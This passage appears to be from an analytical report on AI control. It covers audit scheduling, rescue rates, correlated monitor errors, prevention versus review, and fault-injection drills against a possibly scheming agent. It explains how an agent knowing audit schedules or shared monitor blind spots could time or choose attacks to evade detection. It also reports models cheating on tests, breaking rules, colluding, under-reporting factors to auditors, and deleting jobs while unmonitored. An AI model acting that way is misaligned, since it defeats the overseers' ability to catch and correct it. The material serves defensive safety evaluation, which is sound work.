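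A company that changes its scoring rule needs its red team to search for attacks again. If it only rescores old results, it will probably underestimate the fast attacks. Under immediate-loss scoring, a red team gains nothing by improving the fast attack from 2% to 4%, because the slow attack already scores 10%. Once rescue counts, the fast attack determines the estimate, so the same improvement doubles it.

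The slow attack's 1.1% also assumes that the attack starts on a random day. If it starts immediately after a weekly audit, the harm has a 21% chance of becoming final before the next audit, so a model that knew the schedule could raise the 1.1% to 2.1%, slightly more than the fast attack achieves.

### FlipIt, a game of hidden moves

Game theorists have studied how to schedule a defence against an attacker who may learn the schedule. *FlipIt* (van Dijk, Juels and colleagues, 2013) analyses a game in which a defender and an attacker compete for control of a resource, such as a password. Either player can take control at any time by making a move, but each move carries a penalty. The defender might reset the password, and the attacker might steal the new one. Neither player sees the other's moves, and in the basic game a player has to move to find out who was in control.

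Each player's payoff is

share of time in control − cost per move × moves per day.

The cost of a move is measured in days of control, so a cost of 1.5 is equivalent to a day and a half of control.

In the simplest version, both players move at regular intervals, each from a random starting point that the other doesn't know. Suppose the defender moves every three days and the attacker every four and a half. The attacker then moves during two thirds of the defender's intervals and controls the resource for an average of half of each of those, or a third of the time overall.

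These intervals form a *Nash equilibrium*, in which neither player can gain by changing strategy alone, if a move costs the defender 1 and the attacker 1.5, measured in days of control. The attacker has control for a third of the time, but its moves cost 1.5/4.5, or a third of a day per day, so its payoff is zero. The defender has control for two thirds of the time and its moves also cost a third of a day per day, so its payoff is one third. In general, when the defender's cost per move k₀ is lower than the attacker's cost k₁, the defender moves every 2k₁ days and the attacker every 2k₁²/k₀ days, and the attacker's payoff is zero.

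If the defender resets the system more often than that, the attacker does best by not attacking. Van Dijk and colleagues therefore advise defenders to make resets easy, for example by running software on virtual machines that staff can restore from a clean copy.

Regular resets work badly if the attacker learns, each time it moves, when the last reset happened. It can then work out the schedule, move immediately after every reset and keep control almost all the time. To make this attacker give up, the defender has to reset more often than once every k₁ days, which is twice as often as before.

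The defender can also randomize the time between resets. If the intervals are exponentially distributed, knowing when the last reset happened doesn't help the attacker predict the next one. The attacker then does best by moving at regular intervals or not at all, so it makes no use of what it learns during the game. In simulations, the defender did even better by waiting a fixed time after each reset and then an additional random time. When the penalty per move was twice as large for the attacker as for the defender, this raised the defender's best payoff from 0.50 to 0.72.

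The same reasoning applies to audits. The next table gives the share of successful attacks that cause lasting harm if audits happen once a week on average, find everything and lead to immediate repair.

| Audit schedule | Harm final after 30 days on average (exponential) | Harm final after exactly six days |
|---|---|---|
| Every seven days, and the attacker doesn't know the day | 11% | 14% |
| Every seven days, and the attacker knows the day | 21% | 100% |
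| At exponentially distributed random intervals | 19% | 42% |

Random audits help most when the attacker can count on a delay just shorter than the interval. But they leave some long gaps, so regular audits do better against an attacker who doesn't know the schedule. Van Dijk and colleagues prove a similar result for FlipIt. A company should switch to random intervals unless it is confident that its agent can't learn the schedule.

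Some companies can run only a few audits. *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014) analyses an inspector who has fewer inspections than periods to cover, and a violator who can count the inspections. As long as inspections remain, both sides choose at random in each period. Suppose a company has one audit for the next four weeks, and harm becomes final at the end of the week in which the agent causes it. If the agent knows which week the company will audit, it can always escape by acting in a different week. If the company picks the week at random, the agent succeeds at most three-quarters of the time, even if it can see whether the audit has already happened.

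### Adding detection and reaction times

In FlipIt, a reset is instantaneous and the defender doesn't have to detect an attack first. Farhang and Grossklags built a more realistic game in 2017 by adding Schwartau's three times. An attack takes time p to complete, detection takes d and reaction takes r. The defender checks the system every t_D days at a cost of c_k and resets it, at a further cost of c_D, only if the check finds a completed attack. The attacker attacks every t_A days at a cost of c_A. The players may know all these values, but neither knows exactly when the other will move.

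The payoffs are

defender: share of time in control − c_D/δ − c_k/t_D

attacker: share of time in control − c_A/t_A

where δ is the average time between resets. The share of time in control depends on how the two intervals compare, and there are six cases. At one extreme, the defender checks often enough to find and undo each attack before the next begins, and has control for this share of the time:

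1 − (t_D/2 + d + r)/t_A.

The attacker stays in control until the check that finds the attack, which comes half a checking interval later on average, and then during detection and reaction. If checks are weekly, detection takes two days, reaction takes three days and an attack occurs every 60 days, the attacker is in control about 14% of the time. The protection time p doesn't appear in the formula, so slowing attacks down would not help this defender.

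At the other extreme, the attacker attacks much more often than the defender checks. The defender's share is then (t_A/2 + p)/t_D, which doesn't depend on detection or reaction time. A company in this position would gain nothing from responding faster. To increase its share, it would have to check more often or make attacks take longer.

Farhang and Grossklags show how to find each player's best interval by comparing a short list of candidates. If attacks are infrequent enough, the best checking interval is usually √(2c_k t_A), so a check that costs four times as much should happen half as often.

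They found an equilibrium only numerically, for one set of values: p = 3, d = 10, r = 1, c_k = 5, c_D = 10 and c_A = 0.5. At that equilibrium, the attacker attacks every 14.9 units of time and the defender checks every 28.9. According to their formulas, this defender has control only 36% of the time and gets a payoff of about −0.16, while a defender who never checked would get zero. The result therefore makes sense only for a defender who has to keep checking, and it would be a poor guide to scheduling audits.

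### Applying the games to an AI agent

In both games the attacker's gain is proportional to its time in control. That suits harm that grows slowly, such as overcharging customers by a few pence a day, but not harm with a deadline. Van Dijk and colleagues say their model is for attackers who want persistent control, "as opposed to achieving a one-time mission". An agent that needs only an hour of control to do irreversible damage could succeed against a defender who is in control 99% of the time.

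The results about driving attackers out also depend on the cost of a move. Human intruders have to pay for staff and tools, but an AI agent already working inside a company may be able to attempt an attack for almost nothing. Its main risk could be discovery, after which developers may retrain it or shut it down. In FlipIt, an attacker who is driven out loses only the resource and can try to take it back.

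The 2017 model also uses constant times and assumes that a check never misses a completed attack. In their slides on the model, Farhang and Grossklags list random times as future work. For AI agents, these assumptions would leave out two of the largest uncertainties, since detection latencies vary greatly and some attacks may never be detected.

Computing an equilibrium requires assumptions about what the attacker wants and what it gives up by acting, and developers know neither for a model they don't trust. A leader–follower game fits a control evaluation better. *Defending Against Stealthy Attacks on Multiple Nodes with Limited Resources* (2015) describes security games of this kind, in which the defender commits to a randomised policy and the attacker then acts, having seen the policy but not the random choices that follow from it. The paper objects that a real attacker may also see the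 defender's earlier actions, and that a two-stage game can't capture persistent, stealthy attacks. A developer could address the first objection by telling its red team how often audits happen and when past ones took place, but not when the next ones will be. It could then use the highest probability of lasting harm the red team achieves, without estimating what the model would give up by attacking.

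### When the audit shares the first check's blind spots

The rescue rate in the two-attack example also assumes that the audit recognises attacks that the live checks missed. Suppose a company tests both on 1,000 attacks. The live checks stop 900, and an audit of all 1,000 would also find 900. The table shows four ways these results could overlap, assuming every discovery comes in time for a full repair.

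| Overlap in what they miss | Found by the audit among the 900 stopped | Found by the audit among the 100 that passed | Attempts ending in lasting harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 800 | 100 | 0% |
| What chance would produce | 810 | 90 | 1% |
| Partial | 850 | 50 | 5% |
| Complete | 900 | 0 | 10% |

The audit has a 90% detection rate in every row, but its value ranges from preventing all lasting harm to preventing none.

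Companies may well use language models for both checks, and different models tend to make the same mistakes. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found that their errors had an average correlation of 0.77. For human forecasters, the correlation is typically 0.1 to 0.3. If the two checks' misses were as strongly correlated as the models' errors, the audit in the table would miss about 79 of the 100 attacks that passed, compared with 28 at a correlation of 0.2. The comparison is rough because a wrong forecast is very different from a missed attack.

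Using a more capable model as the auditor may not solve the problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more strongly correlated between individually accurate models and between models from the same developer. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' mistakes become more similar as their capabilities improve. A more capable auditor could still find more attacks, but a company can't assume that the auditor's misses are independent of the live monitor's.

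The table weights the 1,000 attacks equally. An attacker who knew the blind spots would choose an attack that both checks miss, and the rescue rate for that attack would be zero even if the overlap were small.

### The advantages of looking later

An audit can be more thorough than the live check. A live check may have seconds to judge one step, while an auditor can spend an hour on it and read everything the agent did that week. The auditor may then notice that two changes that look harmless separately look suspicious together.

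An auditor can also use methods that didn't exist at the time of the attack. When OpenAI searched its old logs in 2026, it used its latest monitoring methods and found misbehaviour from before the Hugging Face breach. An attacker would have to anticipate such improvements, which is harder than getting past a check it has already encountered.

The auditor may also see the consequences, such as a customer's complaint or a payment to the wrong account. Seeing them helps most when harm grows slowly, because the first small losses can reveal the attack while most of the damage is still preventable. It helps little when the first visible consequence is the injury itself, as in the software example on day 17.

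These advantages could move an audit from the third row of the table to the second or even the first. But we can't assume they will, because a reviewer with an hour may still apply the same checklist as the live monitor.

### Deterrence

The prospect of an audit might also discourage an agent from attacking. In the economist Gary Becker's theory of deterrence, people obey a rule when the expected penalty exceeds what they expect to gain by breaking it. An audit that comes too late to undo the harm could still deter an agent that cares about what happens after it is caught.

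Some evidence suggests that current models cheat less when warned of review. In *Truthgate*, Ghosh (2026) gave 60 programming tasks to Claude Sonnet 5.5. No correct solution could pass the tests, so every pass was a cheat. The model cheated on 22 tasks. It cheated on 8 when a sentence added to its instructions warned that an AI reviewer would read the whole session. It cheated on 6 when the added sentence warned of human review instead, and also on 6 when the sentence was "This session is recorded."

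A plain instruction not to write special cases for the tests reduced cheating the most, to one case. That instruction didn't mention review, so the warnings may have worked partly by reminding the model what its users wanted. The model also hardly resembled a determined attacker. In Ghosh's main study, the Claude models cheated 55 times and admitted it each time they were asked for a final report.

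Other experiments found weaker effects. In *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?* (2026), agents cheated slightly less after learning that a human auditor reviewed their chat, but this comparison was exploratory. They also posted twice as much about their own tasks, mostly to report the faulty test, so they may have treated the auditor as someone to inform. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) found that telling agents they were monitored generally reduced collusion only slightly. In one condition, agents colluded significantly more after learning that someone would monitor their thoughts.

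A weak threat can reduce compliance. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, 2026) tested 12 models on choosing a supplier under a rule that required environmental certification. The cheapest certified supplier cost $2,400 more than the cheapest uncertified one. When the rule was firmly worded and mentioned no penalty, ten of the models complied every time, though they could have broken it. Adding that an audit was unlikely and the fine was $2,400 lowered compliance in seven of the 12, including from 100% to 34% for Gemini 3 Flash and from 100% to 48% for Gemma 4 31B.

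Becker's theory explains why a model might break the rule when the expected fine is smaller than the saving, but not why the same model complied when nobody had mentioned a fine. Okamoto and colleagues compare this to a study of daycare centres in which parents collected their children late more often after the centres introduced a fine, apparently because the parents saw it as a price. A company that tells its agent about rare audits with mild consequences could likewise lead it to break the rules more often.

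How a company selects work for audit also matters. *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (2026) tested models that had to report which factors had influenced a decision. The models left out more factors when their reports affected what the auditor checked than when the auditor's selection didn't depend on the reports. The effect was strong when the incentives were explicit and weaker over repeated rounds. A company should therefore not rely only on agents' own accounts of their work to choose what to audit.

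Even reliable deterrence would make an attempt less likely without lowering the safety estimate, which assumes an attempt. In the two-attack example, the fast attack, if tried, would still end in lasting harm 2% of the time. Deterrence might also be weakest for that attack, because a model whose only goal was to cause the harm would already have succeeded by the time anyone found out.

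## Can later review replace prevention?

In the two-attack example, no audit could lower the 2% estimate, because the fast attack did irreversible harm before any auditor looked. In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, Nagaraj and Lee (2026) argue more generally that only prevention works against irreversible harm. Both work in the US Federal Reserve System, but the monograph is preliminary and gives only their own views. Their numbers are illustrative, so the argument depends on its assumptions.

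Their attacker is usually an outsider who hijacks an agent, for example by hiding instructions in a message the agent reads. The argument applies equally to a model that attacks on its own initiative.

### Expected harm and the three levers

Banks estimate the expected loss on a loan by multiplying the probability of default, the share of the debt they would fail to recover, and the amount owed. Nagaraj and Lee adapt this to AI agents:

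expected harm ≈ probability of harmful action × severity × blast radius

The *blast radius* is how far the harm can reach, measured, for example, by the number of accounts or records affected. An agent is more likely to take a harmful action the more steps it takes before anyone checks its work. If each step has a 0.1% chance of being harmful, the chance of at least one harmful action is about 1.2% after 12 steps and 9.5% after 100.

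Severity is the size of the damage multiplied by 1 − ψ, where ψ (psi) is the probability of rescue, meaning the probability that staff detect the harm in time and then repair it. Suppose an agent has a 1% chance of taking a harmful action that costs $1,000 per account and can reach 50 accounts. The expected harm is $500 if nobody can repair the damage, and $230 if the probability of rescue is 54%.

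Multiplying average values can greatly underestimate expected loss, because an attack may make a harmful action more likely, harder to detect and wider in reach at once. In one of Nagaraj and Lee's simulations, the product of the averages was $838 per session, but the true expected loss was $1,775. Attacks affected only 3% of sessions but accounted for 98% of the worst 1% of sessions.

A company can reduce the harm in three ways. *Review* blocks harmful actions, *reversibility* makes their effects easier to undo or limits their reach, and *prevention* makes an action impossible for the agent. The table simplifies Nagaraj and Lee's examples.

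| Agent | Review | Reversibility | Prevention | Irreversible action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writes and deploys code | Approval gate | Work in a temporary copy | No credentials for live systems | Leaking secrets |
| Trades | Approval by the trading desk | Only assets that are easy to sell | Hard limit on each order | Completing a trade |
| Serves customers | Human approval | Drafts only | No permission to make payments | Issuing a payment |

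Banks also hold capital to absorb unexpectedly large losses, which works because later income can replace lost money. Nagaraj and Lee argue that no reserve can make up for a leaked dataset, so companies have to deal with irreversible harm before it happens.

### Why the other levers cannot replace prevention

The theorem concerns a company that limits its average loss in the worst 1% of sessions. In Nagaraj and Lee's example, the limit is $2,500. They divide the financial harm from a session into a recoverable part and an irreversible, catastrophic part.

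With enough review or reversibility, the recoverable part of the harm shrinks towards zero. Under assumption A3, review cannot intercept an irreversible action and reversibility cannot undo it, so only prevention reduces the catastrophic part. Without prevention, the total loss is therefore at least as large as the catastrophic loss, however much the company spends on review and reversibility.

To turn this into a number, let p be the share of sessions with a catastrophe and θ (the Greek letter theta) the smallest amount a catastrophe can cost. Then

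average loss in the worst 1% of sessions ≥ θ × min(1, p/0.01).

In the example, catastrophes occur in about 0.59% of sessions and cost at least $50,000 each. They therefore make up about 59% of the worst 1% of sessions, and the average loss in those sessions is at least about $30,000. The simulated average was about $148,000, because most catastrophes cost more than the minimum. Both figures are far above the $2,500 limit, so the company needs prevention.

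The conclusion depends on how common and costly catastrophes are. If each catastrophe cost $50,000 and they occurred in fewer than 0.05% of sessions, the company could meet its limit without prevention. Similarly, the 1% minimum in the earlier example, where one successful attack in ten was immediately irreversible, might or might not be acceptable.

Nagaraj and Lee acknowledge that A3 describes how a particular system is built and is "not a universal law". If review blocks a share of the irreversible actions, the minimum loss falls by that share, and review can partly replace prevention. On their numbers, review would have to block about 98% of catastrophes to bring the minimum loss from $148,000 to below $2,500, assuming it blocked cheap and expensive ones equally often.

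One of their simulations doesn't use A3. Reviewers could stop irreversible transfers, and they blocked 90% of the harmful actions they examined, but they had time to examine only some of them. Even with the most review the simulation allowed, about 6.6 sessions in 10,000 ended in catastrophe. At that rate, a company running a million sessions a year would have about 660 catastrophes annually. That figure depends on invented values for the reviewers' success rate and capacity, but it shows that the ability to intercept harmful actions is of limited use if reviewers often miss them or never examine them.

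### Can faster monitoring help?

Nagaraj and Lee also give a version of the argument for monitors that watch an agent as it works, and find that speed is decisive when harm is reversible. In one example, a trading agent would drift to its borrowing limit in 20 seconds. Monitors that check every tenth of a second detect the problem and stop the agent in about 3.6 seconds. If they checked every 30 seconds, detection would take more than 17 minutes by the same formula.

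For irreversible harm they introduce Assumption 4.12, which they call *commit exogeneity*. Under this assumption, an irreversible action takes no time, and its rate depends only on what the agent is able to do. Nothing the monitors do while the agent is running changes that rate. If irreversible actions occur at random at a rate Λ (the Greek letter lambda), the probability of at least one during a period T is

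1 − e^(−ΛT).

If the agent takes one such action every 100 days on average, the probability of at least one in 30 days is about 26%, regardless of how many monitors the company has. The only way to lower that probability is to remove the agent's ability to take the action.

This result follows almost directly from the assumption. Nagaraj and Lee also ran a simulation, but they programmed the catastrophes to occur independently of the monitors, so the probability stayed the same whatever the monitors did. The simulation therefore checks their algebra but isn't evidence about real agents.

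They defend the assumption on the grounds that nobody can intervene during an action that takes no time, but monitors may be able to intervene before it starts. If an agent needs several days of suspicious preparation, staff have a chance to shut it down before it leaks anything. When OpenAI tested its current monitors on records of the Hugging Face breach, the monitors raised an alert more than a day before the agents broke in. Assumption 4.12 is therefore most reasonable for an irreversible action that comes without warning, such as a single payment by an agent that has behaved normally until then.

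### Pushing attackers towards irreversible harm

Better detection could even increase irreversible harm. Nagaraj and Lee model an attacker who divides a fixed amount of effort between detectable and undetectable attacks, and they equate the undetectable ones with irreversible harm. In their model, better detection makes detectable attacks less rewarding, so the attacker shifts effort to undetectable ones.

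The attacker's share of effort on the undetectable attack is

1 / (1 + (a_D/a_U)^(1/(1−α)))

where a_D and a_U are the returns on the detectable and undetectable attacks. The number α (the Greek letter alpha) is between 0 and 1, and a lower value means that extra effort on the same attack brings less additional harm. Suppose the returns start out equal and α is 0.5. The attacker splits its effort evenly, and each attack does 0.71 units of harm. If better detection then reduces the return on the detectable attack by 63%, the attacker puts 88% of its effort into the undetectable one.

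| | Detectable harm | Undetectable harm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before better detection | 0.71 | 0.71 | 1.41 |
| After | 0.13 | 0.94 | 1.07 |

Irreversible harm rises by a third, but total harm falls by about a quarter. In this model, better detection always lowers the total because it leaves the attacker with worse options. A company that could tolerate the reversible harm but not the irreversible harm would still be worse off.

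The result depends on the attacker having a fixed amount of effort that it can move freely between the two attacks. If the attacks required separate resources, making one less rewarding would give the attacker no reason to do more of the other. The model also does not distinguish undetectable harm from irreversible harm, although publishing a customer's medical records is both visible and irreversible. Detecting the attempt before publication could discourage that attack as well.

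Nagaraj and Lee also argue that prevention stays effective for longer. Monitors have to keep improving as attackers become more capable, but an agent without permission to make payments can't make them, however capable it becomes. This is an advantage as long as the agent can't get that permission some other way.

### Holding an action before it takes effect

If a company can delay an action's effect, reviewers can intercept the action and A3 no longer holds for it. Nagaraj and Lee accept that a settlement delay, a confirmation step or a change made in stages would break Assumption 4.12. They count such delays as prevention, because the company has changed what the agent can do on its own, but they list human approval gates under review. The two classifications could be consistent if they depend on when the gate applies. A gate on every payment would count as prevention because it changes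 what the agent can do, while a gate that closes only after a monitor raises an alert would count as review because it depends on the monitor.

The company needs both the delay and the review. If nobody reviews a harmful payment during a three-day delay, the delay only postpones the damage.

#### Holding periods

The simplest delay is a *holding period*, during which staff can still cancel the action. A bank transfer might wait a week before the money leaves, or a deleted database might remain recoverable for a month. Cancelling a pending payment is much easier than recovering the money afterwards, so a hold can shorten the response as well as extend the time available.

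The next table returns to the earlier example, in which 10% of attacks succeed and one in ten successes is immediately irreversible. Weekly audits find everything and lead to an immediate response. The company now holds the actions that would otherwise be immediately irreversible.

| Holding period | Safety estimate |
|---|---|
| None | 2.0% |
| Three days | 1.5% |
| Seven days | 1.0% |

A three-day hold helps only if the weekly audit falls within those three days, which it does three times in seven. An agent that knew the schedule could defeat the hold by acting immediately after an audit. A seven-day hold always includes an audit. If reviewers checked each action before its release, a hold of a few hours might be enough.

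Holding payments delays everyone, including the many customers and suppliers whose payments are harmless. If an agent makes 1,000 payments a day with an average value of $500, a seven-day hold means that $3.5 million is held at any time. The company could hold only large payments or payments to new accounts, but an attacker would then have a reason to make small payments to accounts the company already knows.

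#### Staged releases

In a *staged release*, a company gives a change to a few customers first and to the rest only if nothing goes wrong. This reduces the number of customers a harmful change can affect, but the first customers may still be harmed.

A staged release can also end too early. In the original software example, the company ships the harmful change on day 3 and the change takes effect on day 17. A one-week trial with 1% of customers would end on day 10, before any harm appeared, and the company would then ship the change to everyone else. A three-week trial would reveal the harm while only the first 1% had the change. However, the other 99% would wait three weeks for every improvement, including fixes for security flaws that outsiders might already be exploiting. An attacker who knew the length of the trial could also set the change to take effect after it ended.

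#### Gates before merging

Programmers *merge* a change when they add it to the shared code that the company uses to build its products. A gate before merging keeps the agent's code out of those products until it passes review. Unlike a holding period, a gate has no time limit, so an unreviewed change stays out.

Reviewing every change before it takes effect can take up much of the time the agent was supposed to save. If an agent submits 200 changes a day and each takes 15 minutes to review, the company needs 50 hours of review a day, or 100 if two people read every change. Tired or hurried reviewers would also miss more problems. *Stress-testing asynchronous monitoring of AI coding agents*, from the UK AI Security Institute, found that reviewing actions afterwards was much less burdensome than blocking each one until someone had reviewed it, but gave weaker guarantees.

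A gate can also slow defenders because, as Nagaraj and Lee point out, waiting for human approval adds to reaction time. A company should therefore let staff stop an agent without approval and have a faster procedure for emergency repairs.

#### Actions that cannot wait

Some actions lose their value if delayed. A customer in a live conversation won't wait until tomorrow for each reply, and a trade at today's price may be impossible next week. Delaying other actions is dangerous. An agent that controls a chemical plant may have only seconds to close a valve.

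A company also can't hold an action that bypasses the system imposing the hold. If an agent steals a password and sends money through another account, the holding period on its usual payments doesn't delay that transfer. The hold must therefore be part of a system that the agent cannot change or avoid.

For actions that can't wait, the company can remove the agent's permission to take them or limit the damage each one can do. For instance, a trading system can refuse any order above a certain size. Smaller trades are still irreversible, but no single one can ruin the company. Many harmful trades could still add up to a large loss.

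Prevention can also block useful actions. A customer service agent that can't make payments, for example, can't give refunds. Although the theorem rules out replacing prevention with review and reversibility in Nagaraj and Lee's model, their cheapest acceptable plan doesn't rely on prevention alone. Prevention removes about 99% of catastrophic actions in that plan, but the company still spends more than half of its budget on review and reversibility.

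### When harmful code has passed the gate

In the safety case for the fictional company RobotCorp, Barrett and colleagues mainly used a review gate to answer the objection that shutting down the agent may come too late. The gate works for harmful changes that the review recognises. But the changes that matter most for a safety estimate are those the review misses, and the gate gives staff no extra time to deal with them. The draft still lists the gap between the merge and the quarantine as an objection to the plan.

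The team designed the gate on the assumption that the agent writes code at least as well as the company's best reviewer, has read the entire review process and can spread an attack over many changes. The gate therefore doesn't rely on reviewers outsmarting the agent. Several different tools run on systems that the agent can't alter and check every change, and another check looks at all of the agent's changes together. Two people review any change that affects safety, and neither sees the agent's explanation at first. The plan is sensible, but nobody has measured how many attacks it would catch.

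When staff discover a problem after the merge, the quarantine goes back only to the last version approved as clean, so it could fail if that version already contained a harmful change. Suppose the agent adds a harmful change on day 0, and on day 10 the company misses it and approves a new version as clean. If staff discover a different attack on day 20, the quarantine covers only the last ten days and leaves the first change in place. Quarantining everything the agent has written until staff recheck it would be safer, but removing that much code could stop the product from working.

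A second objection is that the agent may become more capable during the three months the safety case covers. Barrett and colleagues answer that any change to the model, its supporting software or its permissions triggers a new evaluation. Until the agent passes, it can propose code but not merge it. Nagaraj and Lee likewise recommend a new validation whenever a supplier updates the underlying model. Re-evaluation is a good answer if the company knows about every change, so its contract should require the supplier to announce updates in advance.

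The third objection concerns code in robots that customers already own. Besides audits and recalls, the team relies on physical controls that work even when the code is harmful. For example, the robot's hardware limits its output, and the agent's code cannot override those limits. This is prevention in Nagaraj and Lee's sense, and it protects people from irreversible harm.

The physical controls also make the required testing more realistic. The draft limits the probability that scheming causes unacceptable harm through the product's code to 1 in 40,000. Suppose the agent is certain to attempt one harmful change. If the gate were the only protection, it could miss no more than one such change in 40,000. To show this with 95% confidence, testers would have to plant about 120,000 harmful changes, and the gate would have to catch them all. If the physical controls independently prevented 99%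 of the harm from changes that got through, the gate could miss one in 400, and about 1,200 planted changes would be enough.

Barrett and colleagues have not yet set a target for the gate and say the 1 in 40,000 figure needs more justification. The calculation also assumes that a change which passes the gate is no more likely than any other to defeat the physical controls. An agent that knew about the gate and the physical controls could look for a change that defeats both, such as one that makes the robot move well within its force limit but just as a worker reaches underneath it.

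## How should a safety estimate report delayed harm?

The immediate-loss assumption is cautious in the running example. It gives a risk estimate of 10%, but perfect weekly audits would reduce the risk to 1.1%. In other cases, the assumption understates the risk or makes the worse of two safeguards look like the better one.

### Attacks that look harmless when the run ends

A script finds only the kinds of harm that testers wrote it to detect. Suppose a red team makes 500 attempts, and the script finds harm in 50 and scores the other 450 as harmless. In 20 of those 450, the agent has changed a setting that will do damage when the company's monthly billing program next runs. The test lasts two hours, and the billing program doesn't run in that time. The testers therefore report a success rate of 10% when the true rate is 14%.

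The immediate-loss assumption does not help here, because it applies only after testers have recognised an attack as successful. Medical researchers have a similar problem with side effects. According to *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to combining the results of medical studies, a trial with no recorded side effects does not show that a drug is safe. Readers also need to know how thoroughly the researchers looked, how many patients they studied and for how long.

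*Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey of research on agents, recommends longer test runs and "delayed-effect probes", in which the harm appears only after several intermediate actions. Neither would reveal harm that takes three weeks to appear. But testers can compare the system before and after each run, and mark an attempt as unresolved if it left a change that nobody can explain. With 20 unresolved attempts, the success rate is between 10% and 14%, and a cautious estimate would be 14%.

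### Choosing the wrong safeguard

Suppose a company can afford only one of two packages. Package A has strict live checks that let 8% of attacks through, and no later audit. Package B lets 10% through and includes weekly audits. Package A does better under immediate-loss scoring, but under the assumptions of the running example, the probability of lasting harm is 8% with package A and 1.1% with package B.

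Package B would still be better with much worse audits, as long as staff rescued more than one in five successful attacks. If the delay before harm becomes final averages 30 days and audits find everything, one audit every 149 days would be just enough to reach that threshold. But if the attacker can do harm that is irreversible from the start, the audits don't help and package A is better. The company can't choose sensibly until it knows the rescue rate for the worst attack on each package.

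Even improving the live checks can make things worse. *Assessing asymmetric fault-tolerant software* (Popov and Strigini, 2010) analysed systems in which one program does the work and another checks it for errors. Repairing the main program can increase the number of undetected errors if the repair replaces an error the checker would have caught with one it misses.

The same could happen with an agent. Suppose the live checks let through 100 attacks in 1,000, and staff fail to prevent lasting harm in 11 of those cases. A new version lets through only 80, but more of them look normal to the auditors, so staff fail in 20 cases. The immediate-loss figure falls from 10% to 8%, while the probability of lasting harm rises from 1.1% to 2%.

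### Testing staff with planted attacks

To claim credit for rescue, a company would have to show that its staff really do find and undo successful attacks. Engineers who build fault-tolerant computers use a method called *fault injection*, in which they deliberately introduce faults and record whether the system copes. A drill for an AI agent could work like this:

1. Testers take an attack that passed the live checks and make a harmless version. For example, they replace code that overcharges customers with code that writes a line to a file.
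2. They estimate when the real attack would have become irreversible, and write down this deadline before the drill begins.
3. Somebody outside the audit team plants the change at a random time.
4. The auditors, who don't know about the drill, work as usual. The testers record when someone recognises the change as harmful and when staff finish undoing it.
5. The drill counts as a rescue if staff finish before the deadline.

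When the drills end, some planted changes may still be undiscovered. Arlat, Costes and colleagues (1993), in *Fault Injection and Dependability Evaluation of Fault-Tolerant Systems*, point out that the system might have handled such a fault later or might never have handled it, and that the test can't show which. Statisticians call such results *right-censored*. Arlat and colleagues estimate the system's *coverage* at time t, the share of faults handled by then, as

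C(t) = N(t)/n

where n is the number of faults they injected and N(t) is the number that the system had handled by time t. Every unhandled fault counts as a failure, so the coverage measured at the end of the test is a pessimistic estimate of what the system would eventually achieve.

Suppose staff find 24 of 30 planted changes within 60 days, taking eight days on average. Counting the six missed changes as taking 60 days each raises the average to 18.4 days, which is still too low if staff would have needed longer to find them. A report should therefore give the share found by each day, which in this example reaches 80% by day 60.

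Leaving out unfinished drills would also overstate the auditors' discovery rate. *Extensions to decision curve analysis, a novel method for evaluating diagnostic tests* describes the same mistake in studies of five-year survival. If researchers drop survivors followed for less than five years, recent patients count only if they die. Suppose the company also has 20 drills that began last week, and staff have already found eight of the changes. If it drops the other 12 and adds those eight to its 24 discoveries in 30 earlier drills, the rate rises from 80% to 84%, or 32 discoveries in 38 drills.

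Ending a drill early can also bias the data, depending on the reason. Lancaster University's course notes *Censoring* give the example of a fire alarm that cuts an experiment short, which does not bias the data because the alarm has nothing to do with the result. But if testers remove a planted change because it has begun to slow down the website, the drills they stop may be the ones in which staff were slowest to notice the change.

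Latencies are worth reporting because they can greatly affect how dependable a system is, as Arlat and Crouzet (1996) confirmed in *Estimation of time-dependent coverage*. The exact shape of the latency distribution mattered little, but only in systems that eventually handle nearly every fault. A company's auditors may handle a much smaller share.

### Setting the time horizon

*Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) includes the time horizon among the questions that a risk assessment for agents should answer. Without a stated horizon, a company could lower its estimate by looking at a shorter period. If delays are exponential with a mean of 30 days, only 21% of successful attacks do irreversible harm within a week. A company that never audited anything could therefore report a 2.1% probability of lasting harm by counting only the first seven days. Over 90 days, its estimate would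 be 9.5%.

The horizon should be long enough for most of the expected harm to become final. If staff have not found a planted change by the end of the horizon, the drill should count as a failure.

### Which attacks to plant

Arlat and colleagues recommend choosing faults at random from those that engineers expect in operation. This works well for some physical faults. Popov and Strigini give the example of a computer that cosmic rays occasionally disturb. Engineers can expose the computer to stronger radiation of the same kind, and it should handle about the same share of faults as in ordinary use.

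They see no such reason for confidence about software faults. If the faults or the tasks change, the true coverage could in principle be anything from 0 to 100%, whatever the test found. An attack by an AI model is at least as hard to represent in a test, because the model can choose the kind of attack that auditors handle worst. A company should therefore plant examples of every serious kind of attack that its red team has found and keep a separate rescue rate for each.

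All of the planted attacks should be ones that got past the live checks, since the auditors may miss the same kinds of attacks as those checks. A rescue rate no longer applies after the company replaces its live checks, because different attacks will get through.

Past incidents can also supply test cases. OpenAI tested a new monitoring system for long-running models by replaying a small set of situations in which the model had previously misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged all the remaining misses to be of low severity. These results are useful evidence about known problems, but they can't show how the monitor would perform against a new kind of attack. After cybersecurity incidents in 2026, Anthropic acknowledged that its pre-release auditing had given no warning of misalignment that severe. It has since added tests for the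 behaviours involved, including a misconfigured security exercise with no solution inside the permitted scope.

Some drills should take place where monitoring is weak. According to ai.rud.is (2026), a blog discussing Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, the cyber incidents that led Anthropic to raise its rating of misalignment risk all happened in an area where monitoring sampled only 0.2% of activity. In another case, an unmonitored agent deleted many computing jobs, and staff found out only because the jobs were gone. An audit of a random 0.2% of actions would find at most about one harmful action in 500, so it would barely change a 10% success rate.

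The report should also state which parts of the system the drills tested. Anthropic corrected its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) to clarify that its red-teaming had covered one key component of its monitoring system rather than the full system.

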